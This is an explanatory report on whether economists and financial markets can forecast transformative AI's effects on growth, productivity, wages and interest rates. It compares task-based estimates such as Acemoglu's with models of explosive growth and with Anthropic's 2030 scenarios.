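# Can economists and financial markets forecast transformative AI?

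## Deciding what is being forecast and who is forecasting it

Economists, AI researchers, professional forecasters and investors all predict how artificial intelligence will affect economic growth, employment and borrowing costs. Governments rely on such predictions when they set budgets and pension promises, and companies do when they decide how many data centres to build. The predictions vary widely. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) compared fourteen published estimates of excess growth, meaning growth on top of what the economy would achieve without AI. The lowest, from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, is 0.07 percentage points a year. The highest, 30% a year, comes from GATE, a model that Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, present as a bridge between economists and AI practitioners.

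Growth compounds, so an annual rate is hard to judge by eye. An economy that grows at rate *g* every year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 5% | 14 | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 15% | 5 | 4 times | 8 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times | 51 times |

Two per cent is the ordinary case. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the typical baseline of US government agencies and private forecasters at 2.0% a year for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Adding Acemoglu's 0.07 points to 2% growth would bring the next doubling forward by about fourteen months. At 30%, output would double between one US presidential election and the next. (For 15% growth a reader may also meet a doubling time of four and a half years,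 as in Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026); with ordinary annual compounding it is almost exactly five.)

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer the country will be in fifteen years, then converting the answer into an annual growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes only 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6%. Their own baseline for the next ten to fifteen years is 4–5%, which they contrast with the 10–15% that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has mentioned and the 30% or more in Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*.

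### What a growth figure measures

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year, and GDP growth normally means growth after subtracting inflation. Acemoglu's 0.07 points are an addition to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The 1.5 points from the bank Goldman Sachs, also in Cunningham's table, are an addition to growth in labour productivity, or output per unit of work. The 30% from GATE is the total growth rate of world output.

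A standard approximation connects these measures:

growth in output ≈ growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital) + (labour's share × growth in labour)

If labour receives 60% of income and capital 40%, then 10% more capital raises output by about 4% even when total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technology, does not change. A building boom can therefore raise GDP without any measured improvement in technology.

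One scenario can yield several accurate headline figures, depending on the measure and the period. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's own institute, works out three possible paths for the US economy to 2030. In the extreme one, GDP growth reaches 15% a year, and GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. TFP rises by 13.4% over six years, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* converts to 2.1 points a year. Such figures are easy to confuse. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares Acemoglu's 0.71% with 18% in a scenario of Anton Korinek's and calls the gap 25-fold. But 0.71% is a ten-year total and 18% is an annual rate. With both as annual rates, the gap is more than 200-fold, though this still compares TFP with GDP.

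A model's output may also differ from what its builder believes. Ege Erdil, lead author of the GATE paper, does not personally predict 30% growth over the next ten years. According to Cunningham, he regards that figure as what the model gives under some reasonable settings. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Such results are conditional forecasts, which describe an outcome assuming that something else happens, such as rapid AI progress. To turn one into an ordinary forecast, somebody has to estimate how likely the assumption is to hold.

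### Capability, adoption and economic effect

A forecast of a single date or growth rate often combines three questions: what AI will be able to do, how fast people and firms will adopt it, and how that will affect output, jobs and interest rates.

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. This definition concerns only capability, so such a system could exist inside one laboratory while the economy carried on as before. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and must change living standards or survival prospects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), researchers often express this as a number, such as a tenfold acceleration in growth.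 If growth started at 2% a year, that would mean 20%.

Adoption comes between AI's capabilities and its economic effects. Korinek, who leads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and the two may both be right. The length of the gap is disputed, since factories took decades to gain from electricity, but software spreads over the internet almost at once and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own installation.

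Radiology shows what happens when a forecaster doesn't separate these questions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto conference that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten, according to the fuller quotation in Inside Story. He was at least partly right about capability, but how right is still debated. AI Frontiers describes AI as more accurate than most radiologists at reading medical images. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the talk, thinks this is true only where people have put effort into detection and the data are clean, which he considers a minority of cases.

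Hinton was wrong about jobs, whoever is right in that argument. US residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and the average radiologist earned $571,000 that year, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won’t replace human workers* cites official projections that radiology employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Radiologists interviewed by CNN pointed to an ageing population and rising demand for scans. Hinton drew a conclusion about the demand for doctors from a forecast about reading images. That inference needs its own evidence, because automating some tasks often makes the remaining ones more valuable.

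AI's economic effect can come from building it or from using it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without the data-centre boom. Construction alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Companies import most of the equipment, and imports do not add to GDP. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brought the estimate to about 0.6%. Furman left out productivity gains because he thinks they are small so far and debatable. Federal Reserve staff reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They find that AI use is growing rapidly, that most firms use it lightly or not at all, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. An investor who foresaw the spending boom has therefore been right about spending,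 but it is still unclear whether that spending will raise productivity.

### Interest rates and bond prices

Interest rates are the closest thing financial markets have to a forecast of growth, so a few terms need defining. A bond is a loan that investors can resell. Its yield is the annual return at its current price. Since the promised payments are fixed, the yield falls when the price rises. For example, a bond that makes a single payment of $1,000 in ten years yields 5% a year if it costs $614. If investors come to demand 6%, the price drops to $558, and whoever holds the bond loses 9%.

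The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A bond that yields 5% when investors expect 2% inflation offers a real rate of about 3%. The US government also sells bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields are already real rates.

The timing of the reward matters for AI forecasting. Someone who predicts 15% growth in 2035 must wait until 2035 to be proved right, but someone who holds or sells a ten-year bond gains or loses as soon as other investors change their minds.

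### The forecasters

Business-cycle forecasters work at central banks, finance ministries and commercial banks. They predict growth, inflation and unemployment over the next few quarters or years, and their employers want numbers for the next budget or interest-rate decision. Their methods rely on the economy behaving much as it has in recent decades. This assumption is usually reasonable, but transformative AI would make it false.

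Growth economists work on a longer timescale, studying why some countries became rich and others did not, and they are used to thinking about changes in the growth rate itself. Universities reward them for explanations, though, and hardly any careers depend on whether a growth model got a particular decade right. Economists who study AI draw on growth theory and labour economics, and now have their own literature, including Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026). Karger and colleagues recruited economists who publish on AI, speakers at conferences on the subject, and faculty at the hundred leading economics departments for their survey, so "what economists think" may combine the views of people who have spent years on AI with those of people who have barely looked at it. The groups also overlap, since Korinek, for example, has a post at Anthropic.

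AI researchers and company leaders see new systems before the public does, sometimes by months, but few of them have any training in how hospitals or construction firms change the way they work. Moll and Imas, who fully expect an explosion in capabilities, suspect that insiders extrapolate from their immediate surroundings to the rest of the economy, and that some of the insiders' reasoning is motivated. Company leaders must also raise money and recruit staff. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms spending most on AI are often those making the boldest claims about timing, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those claims.

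Superforecasters are people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve fairly soon. They have demonstrated forecasting skill, which few AI researchers have done, but most lack the researchers' knowledge of the technology. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise deserves more weight here.

Investment analysts forecast companies' sales and profits, usually a few years ahead at most, for clients who buy and sell shares. Traders put money behind their views, which gives them a strong reason to predict prices correctly. A trader who correctly expects AGI in 2035 earns nothing extra from that forecast unless other investors come to share it while the trader still holds the position.

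### Evidence of skill

To show skill, a forecaster needs a dated forecast, a way to judge the outcome that both sides of an argument would accept, and a simple forecasting rule to outperform. Hinton's forecast had an approximate date but no agreed test for "better than radiologists", so people can still dispute the half about capability ten years later.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is a good example of how to define what is being forecast. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and a partner that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within one year at some point before the end of 2033. The terms specify the official data series. They measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession cannot by itself win the bet, and they count only humans in the population. If a result falls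 between 14.5% and 15.5%, the government's third estimate for the quarter settles the bet.

At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even when the probability *p* satisfies 240*p* = 60(1 − *p*), which gives 20%. If the parties care only about the expected payout, MacAskill's side must think the probability is higher than 20% and Moll's side must think it is lower. This inference is slightly uncertain, because an extra dollar may matter less to people in a booming economy and some of the bettors may be trying to make a point. The bet also tests only economic effect, so Moll would win if AGI arrived in 2029 and 8% growth followed.

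Other bets use different criteria. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes one between Matthew Barnett, a co-author of the GATE model, and Ted Sanders on whether world output or world energy use will exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043.

Someone who predicts every January that the US economy will grow by about 2% will often come close without knowing anything about technology. A forecaster therefore shows skill by making smaller errors than this simple rule over many forecasts. When the forecasts are probabilities, a forecaster can also show skill by being well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

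No one has a track record of forecasting transformative AI, because it has not happened. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee good calibration on long, vague ones. They cite a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured discussion. Forecasts can also affect the outcome, since a confident prediction of AGI draws in money and talent that may bring it closer.

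Waiting for results is of limited help in judging forecasters. Suppose growth jumps to 15% in 2033. Until then, a person who predicts "about 2%" each January will probably score better than one who expected the jump, whose apparent misses will look much like those of someone who was simply wrong.

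## Estimating productivity gains from the tasks AI can do

Because the outcomes are years away, anyone who wants to judge a growth forecast now has to look at how the forecaster arrived at it. Most of the lower estimates come from one short calculation, which Daron Acemoglu set out in a 2024 working paper and which other economists have repeated with different numbers. It works with tasks, such as reviewing a contract or answering a customer's complaint, rather than with whole jobs:

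TFP gain over ten years = share of work exposed to AI × share of exposed work worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

Work is "exposed" if AI could do it or greatly shorten the time it takes. Some exposed work isn't worth automating. For a task that takes one employee an hour a week, buying and adapting a system may cost a firm more than it saves. The last term converts a saving on wages into a saving on the whole task. If wages make up 57% of what a task costs and AI saves a quarter of the wages, the task becomes about 14% cheaper.

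The multiplication rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one activity becomes slightly cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the percentage saving times the activity's share of GDP. If a country spends 5% of its income on bookkeeping, and bookkeeping becomes 10% cheaper, the country can do as much bookkeeping as before and have 0.5% of its resources left over. People will also adjust, perhaps by ordering more bookkeeping or moving some bookkeepers to other work, but Hulten showed that this adds almost nothing if the change is small and the economy was efficient to begin with. In an efficient economy, the last hour of work is worth about the same in every use, so moving a few hours around gains little. An economist can therefore estimate the productivity gain from just the activity's share of GDP and the percentage saving.

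### Acemoglu's inputs

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the published version of the paper, took the inputs from existing studies. About 20% of work, measured by its share of GDP, counts as exposed. This figure comes from ratings by Tyna Eloundou and co-authors of what large language models could do. The share worth automating is 23%, from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and co-authors, who estimated how many vision tasks US firms could profitably hand to AI at current costs. The labour saving is 27%, the average from two studies of AI assistants, one of professional writing and one of customer service. With labour's share of costs at 57%, the calculation is:

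0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071, or 0.71% over ten years

That figure is from the 2024 draft. The MIT Stone Center's comparison lists a labour share of 53.5% for Acemoglu, which lowers the total to 0.66%. With either figure, the gain is about 0.07 percentage points a year.

The first two inputs matter most. A fifth times 23% is 4.6%, which is the share of the economy's work that Acemoglu expects AI to affect within ten years. Even if AI did all of that work without any labour cost, the total productivity gain would be only 2.6%.

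Acemoglu also thinks that 0.71% is probably too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Much other work depends on context and has no objective result for a system to learn from. When he accounted for this in the draft, his estimate fell below 0.55%. GDP would rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity encourages investment. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu puts the GDP gain at 1.1–1.6% over the decade.

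The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that a gain of 0.71 percentage points *a year* would have been plausible. Two other economists soon got nearly the same figure using Acemoglu's own formula.

### Changing one input at a time

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) kept the formula and the 57% labour share but chose higher values for the other three inputs. The table starts from Acemoglu's draft and replaces one input in each row.

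| Change | Exposed | Worth automating | Labour cost saved | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 2024 draft | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| More work exposed | 60% | 23% | 27% | 2.1% |
| More of it worth automating | 60% | 50% | 27% | 4.6% |
| Larger savings (Aghion and Bunel's result) | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |

The final row works out at 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure. No single change is larger than threefold.

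The tripling of exposure is the most doubtful of the three. Aghion and Bunel took the 60% from a study that looked at the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. A job can depend heavily on an ability that AI has and still be hard to automate, as radiology has been. The study also reported a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assumed is about equal to the share of GDP.

Their case for a higher profitable share is stronger. Acemoglu's 23% reflects what AI cost at the time of the vision study, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper in that time. Aghion and Bunel cite an estimate that computing costs fall by 22% a year. The vision study projects that the profitable share would reach about 50% after ten years at that pace, and about 80% if costs halved every year. However, both papers apply results about computer vision to language models, and nobody knows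 how well those results apply there.

Acemoglu's estimate of the savings left out an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster with an AI assistant, because he considered the task too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it. For customer-service staff, they used the 25% improvement seen after a few months of AI use rather than the 14% seen in the first month. The average of these two figures and a third estimate, 40%, is about 40%.

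Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 points a year when they use the lowest published value for every input, and 1.24 when they use the highest. They say this range mainly shows how uncertain the exercise is. Their preferred figure gets some support from a separate method, in which they assume that AI will raise productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s (1.3 points a year) or computers did in the United States around 2000 (0.8 points).

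### The Penn Wharton and OECD estimates

Aghion and Bunel reached a higher exposure figure by using a different study. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, got 40% from the same ratings Acemoglu had used to get 20%. Arnon works at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania.

Eloundou's team sorted tasks into five bands, according to whether AI could do none of the task, less than half, 50–90%, 90–99% or all of it. For convenience, it also scored the bands 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu wanted to count tasks of which AI could do more than half. He read the score of 0.5 as "exactly half" and left that band out, although it was defined as 50–90%. Arnon included the band with a weight of 70%, and raised the weight of the next band from 75% to 95%. Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better,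 and adopting it would by itself double Acemoglu's total to about 1.4%.

Arnon keeps the 23% from the vision study, so AI can initially affect just under 10% of GDP. He lets this share grow to around 15% over two decades and raises the labour saving from 25% to 40% as the technology improves. He also accounts for how quickly firms adopt AI, using personal computers, the internet and cloud computing as a guide. Ten years after those technologies reached the mass market, 40–50% of workers were using them. He estimates that AI adds 0.01 percentage points to annual TFP growth in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 and about 0.2 at its peak in 2032, after which the contribution fades because most of the profitable uses are already in place. He projects that productivity will be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075 than it would be without AI.

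In the OECD paper *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) applied the method to each sector separately, using projected adoption rates instead of a single profitable share. They then fed the results into a model of how sectors buy from one another, which let them check for a Baumol effect. If software becomes cheap and nursing does not, nursing takes up a growing share of total spending, and the economy's average productivity growth moves towards that of nursing. They estimated the overall gain at 0.25–0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or 0.4–0.9 points of labour productivity growth.

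### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The OECD economists have since raised their estimates. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended the work to the G7 countries, using newer adoption data. For the countries most exposed to AI, they projected 0.4–1.3 points of labour productivity growth a year, depending on how fast AI is adopted. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) covers 65 US industries and puts the upper estimate for TFP at 0.9 points, 50% higher than the 2024 figure. Gains in finance, information technology and professional services could be thirty times those in farming, fishing and mining. They found that the Baumol effect is small if workers and capital can move between sectors or if customers readily shift their spending.

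The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares projections for the US Congress, expects productivity to grow faster as firms adopt generative AI (CBO 2026). CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* says this was the first time the agency had included such an adjustment in its baseline. Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* reports that the adjustment adds 0.1 percentage points to annual TFP growth, which leaves output 1% higher in 2036. That is between Acemoglu's estimate and Arnon's. The agency's reasoning, quoted in Quartz, refers to AI applications "currently in production", so the projection covers only the spread of existing products. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the office, told Columbia Gorge News that he would now include a bigger boost, though he doubted that anybody could know.

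Estimates based on actual use of AI are much higher. According to the post *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic applied the same framework to records of the work people bring to its model, Claude, and estimated 0.7–1.8 points a year. These records address one weakness of the older inputs but introduce another, because people bring Claude the tasks at which they have found it useful. The savings on those tasks probably overstate what AI would save on exposed work in general. Anthropic also benefits if people believe the number is large.

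### Exposure ratings from the GPT-4 period

Karger and colleagues describe the Eloundou ratings as estimates of what GPT-4, released in 2023, could do with some supporting software. An economist who uses those ratings in a ten-year forecast counts no gains, even in the final year, from tasks beyond that generation of models. The evidence on savings is about as old, since the writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5 and the consulting experiment in Arnon's list used GPT-4. In both experiments, people did the work with help from AI, so the results provide little evidence about systems that complete a job alone.

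Arnon allows for some improvement by letting the savings and the profitable share rise over time. But his broadest reading of the ratings, which adds tasks where AI could do less than half the work, only raises exposure to 48% and the gain by 2075 to 4.4%. Korinek and colleagues also used the Eloundou ratings for the much bolder scenarios they published in September 2026. In these, AI affects 20%, 30% or 50% of tasks by 2030, values chosen as the low end, the middle and near the high end of what the ratings allow. Their extreme scenario therefore has AI affecting nearly as many tasks as people thought feasible in the GPT-4 period, with much faster adoption and larger savings than Acemoglu assumed.

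### Large changes

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. We can check whether this explains the low results by using the work of Korinek and colleagues, who solve their model exactly and also give the simple multiplication. In their middle scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks, firms use it 40% of the time those tasks come up, and each use cuts the cost by 36% (0.45 in the paper's logarithmic units). Labour's share is 60%.

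0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3.2%

The exact answer is 2.9%. In the extreme scenario, the multiplication gives 14.4%, by MIT Stone Center's calculation, and the full model gives 13.4%. The multiplication slightly overstates the gain in both cases because Korinek and colleagues treat tasks as complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the others. A hospital whose paperwork becomes very cheap still needs surgeons and nurses, so further savings on paperwork apply to a shrinking share of its costs. If customers could easily replace expensive tasks with cheap ones, the multiplication would understate the gain. For gains of this size, the choice of inputs affects the estimate far more than the approximation does.

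### Better machines, new tasks and new ideas

Several omissions do push the estimates down. One is that a single figure for the saving per task leaves out how the saving grows after a firm adopts AI. The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm which automates gradually will switch to a machine once it can do a task as cheaply as a worker, so the firm saves nothing at first. The savings grow later because machines improve faster than people do. If the cost of doing a task by machine falls by 20% a year, then after ten years it is 89% below the worker's cost at the time of the switch. At that rate, Acemoglu's 27% saving is closer to what a firm would save after a year or two.

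These estimates also leave out new tasks. Past technologies created work that nobody had listed beforehand, and a calculation that starts from a list of existing tasks cannot include it. Acemoglu takes seriously the possibility that generative AI might create new tasks for people, but he sees no basis for a number and told MIT, "I don't think we know those yet." Arnon likewise leaves out new products and tasks, as well as any rise or fall in quality.

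These estimates leave out invention, the omission that could have the largest effect. In the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026) conference session, Martin Baily and three co-authors compared AI with the light bulb, the electric dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb made people more productive until everyone had one, and then growth went back to normal. The dynamo kept improving and led to further inventions, and the microscope made research itself more productive. Baily and co-authors think generative AI resembles the dynamo and the microscope, whereas Acemoglu's formula treats it as a light bulb. Aghion and Bunel say they left out the production of ideas, so in this respect their figure is a lower bound. They say they also left out a possible drag on growth, since a few large firms control the data and computing power that AI needs and might hold back competitors.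 Models in which AI speeds up research can give far higher growth, though Korinek and colleagues, who include a limited version of this effect, find that it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030.

### Whether the formula can produce transformative AI

Acemoglu's multiplication understates the productivity gain when its inputs are very large. Suppose that all work is exposed, all of it is worth automating and AI eliminates the entire labour cost. The multiplication then gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.57, a gain of 57% over ten years or about 4.6% a year. That would be extraordinarily fast TFP growth, but it is implausibly small for a world in which nobody needs to work. It is also wrong by the formula's own logic, because if the cost of producing everything falls by 57%, the same resources produce 2.3 times as much, a gain of 130%. Measuring the saving as a fall in cost or as a rise in output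 gives nearly the same answer for a 1% change, but here the second figure is more than double the first.

A fuller model built on the same accounting can produce much larger gains. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs 30% of the economy's work by 2030 and cuts the cost of each task by 55%. These inputs produce the 32% rise in GDP and the 15% annual growth described earlier. GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because firms that replace workers with machines have to build the machines. Nearly all of the change comes after 2027. With the modest inputs, the same equations give a GDP gain of 1.6%, close to Acemoglu's.

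Task-based accounting can therefore project a few years of transformative growth if economists assume large enough values for AI's capability, its adoption and the resulting savings. The method gives no reason to expect those values. It also doesn't project permanently faster growth, because once firms have automated everything worth automating, the economy is larger but grows at roughly its old rate, as in Arnon's projection after the 2030s.

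Economists who use the formula can reply that it was never meant to do this. Acemoglu wanted to estimate the next ten years from quantities that researchers had already measured, and a finance ministry setting a budget may reasonably prefer such an estimate to one that depends on technology that doesn't exist yet. The method also makes errors easy to find. Arnon could trace a twofold difference to the treatment of one band of tasks, which would be much harder to do with an expert's overall impression.

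This is a good defence of the formula as a forecast that assumes AI will stay roughly as capable as it was when the researchers took their measurements. But ten years is a long time to assume that, and the formula's users have already raised several of their inputs within two years. A forecaster who thinks AI will stall can use Acemoglu's 0.07 points as an estimate of the resulting productivity gain, but the figure isn't evidence that AI will stall, because he assumed it would.

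## Forecasting growth if AI can do most work

A forecaster who expects AI to take over most work needs a model in which the savings from automation aren't limited to a fixed list of tasks. Forecasts of explosive growth, which most writers define as output growing by more than 30% a year, rely on a feedback loop in which output funds more AI, the AI does work that only people could do before, and output rises again. AI may also speed up invention, which would make each round of growth larger.

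### How growth could feed on itself

Tom Davidson's report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gives a single explanation for why growth in world output sped up greatly over the past 10,000 years and why output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. In farming societies, extra output fed extra people, who produced more and had more ideas. In the late nineteenth century, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra workers. Davidson argues that AI that could replace workers would restore the link between output and labour, because an economy can spend its output on building more AI.

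If capital receives 40% of income, doubling the stock of machines and buildings without adding workers raises output by about 32%, and each further doubling adds another 32%. If AI can do the work, the same investment also adds to the workforce, and doubling the capital doubles output. Growth then depends on how much of the output people reinvest:

growth = share of output reinvested × output per dollar of capital − share of capital that wears out

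Suppose a dollar of AI and machinery yields 50 cents of output a year, people reinvest 30% of that output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. The economy then grows by 0.30 × 0.50 − 0.05, or 10% a year. If the dollar yields a dollar of output instead, growth is 25%. *The AI Industrial Explosion* does a similar calculation using US data on what each industry buys from the others. It estimates that a fully automated economy that concentrated on the industries needed to copy itself could double in about a year, or in about two years at moderate saving rates, without any new technology.

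Invention matters because better technology raises the output from each dollar of capital. At present this part of the loop fades because new ideas get harder to find. With the values Korinek and colleagues take from earlier research, 10% more research eventually adds only about 3.5% to the stock of ideas. An economy 3.5% richer can pay for 3.5% more research, which adds another 1.2%, and each later round adds about a third as much as the one before. If capital replaced labour everywhere, each new idea would also speed up the building of more AI and machines, and growth would keep accelerating. Charles Jones of Stanford makes the same point in a passage quoted in AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely*, arguing that doubling everything investment can buy, including research, would more than double output because everyone can use the same idea at once.

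Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of this kind in a paper first circulated in 2023 and revised in 2026. According to Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), they derive the conditions under which extensive automation changes the pattern of growth and labour's share of income. Trammell has since argued on the podcast Epoch After Hours that the debate relies too heavily on one model by Jones, in which only a shortage of research effort limits technological progress.

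In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude that AI able to broadly replace human labour might plausibly make growth about ten times as fast. They assess nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and find that these do not decisively rule this out. They criticise many of the objections for lacking numbers. For example, someone may argue that physical limits will slow growth without estimating how much growth those limits would still allow.

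The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises both reports, calling them useful thought experiments whose results follow from removing labour from the equation for output. That is a fair description of the mathematics, but assuming that AI can do all the work means removing labour from the equation. Growth is harder to forecast if AI can do nearly all the work.

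### When some work does not improve

Suppose half of all tasks, measured by spending, become 100 times as productive and the other half do not change. The effect on output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace expensive things with cheap ones. With an elasticity of 1 (the Cobb–Douglas case), each half's share of spending stays the same however cheap one half becomes. An elasticity of 0.5 makes the tasks strong complements, like paperwork and surgery in the hospital example.

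Cobb–Douglas: 100^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 10

Elasticity of 0.5: 1 ÷ (0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1.98

Output rises tenfold in the first calculation and slightly less than doubles in the second. The second also assumes that workers stay where they are. If they can move freely, about 91% of them end up in the half that has not improved, and output rises 3.3 times. (In the Cobb–Douglas case nobody has a reason to move.)

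| Case | Rise in output | Annual growth if it takes 10 years | Annual growth if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas | 10 times | 25.9% | 12.2% |
| Elasticity 0.5, workers move | 3.3 times | 12.7% | 6.2% |
| Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | 1.98 times | 7.1% | 3.5% |

These rates are in addition to growth from other causes. They range from 3.5% to 26% a year for the same technical achievement, so a forecaster who is certain about AI's capabilities can still be very unsure about growth. The evidence also leaves the elasticity uncertain. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, based on a study of three broad groups of occupations, but they report estimates above and below 1. Jones and Tonetti assume a value below 0.5.

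Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may be limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks weak links and thinks they will slow AI's effect, perhaps for decades, but not prevent it. Jones's examples of work that people may still be doing decades from now include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Jones thinks the rate could pass 5% if AI eventually automates nearly every weak link.

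In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), an investor replies that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. The investor's evidence is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks in tests, mostly of software work. The investor expects physical work to follow the same pattern. It may, but the argument assumes that it will, which is the point in dispute.

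### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek and colleagues, includes 15% growth in its extreme scenario, but it is not a model of explosive growth because it leaves out most of the feedback loop. In the model, new ideas make workers more productive but do not help AI to automate anything, and robots do not improve quickly. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research makes the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger by 2030. The growth comes from AI spreading very fast through office work, and it would slow once AI had spread everywhere it could.

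The model divides workers into those in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up 62% of the total, and everyone else. AI affects only the cognitive occupations. For each scenario, Korinek and colleagues choose how many tasks AI can affect, how often firms use it for those tasks, how much it saves each time, and how often it does the task alone instead of helping a worker. When AI works alone, the wages for that task become income for the machines' owners. Displaced office workers have to look for jobs elsewhere, and some stay unemployed for a while because wages adjust slowly and a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician.

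| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
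| Labour's share of income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Growth in the substantial scenario is already unusual, since growth was 4.7% in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and owners of capital receive nearly all the extra output. Among workers, electricians and carers gain about as much as office workers lose.

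The extreme scenario also requires a very large amount of investment. By 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The model starts with capital worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP, and firms would have to install almost all of it within three and a half years. That averages more than half of GDP every year on top of ordinary investment. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital respond to higher returns more strongly than past saving rates would allow. They argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and firms can build in a year or two. When they make capital respond a third as strongly, the extreme gain in GDP falls from 32% to 21%, and the average wage drops 9% below its no-AI path instead of rising.

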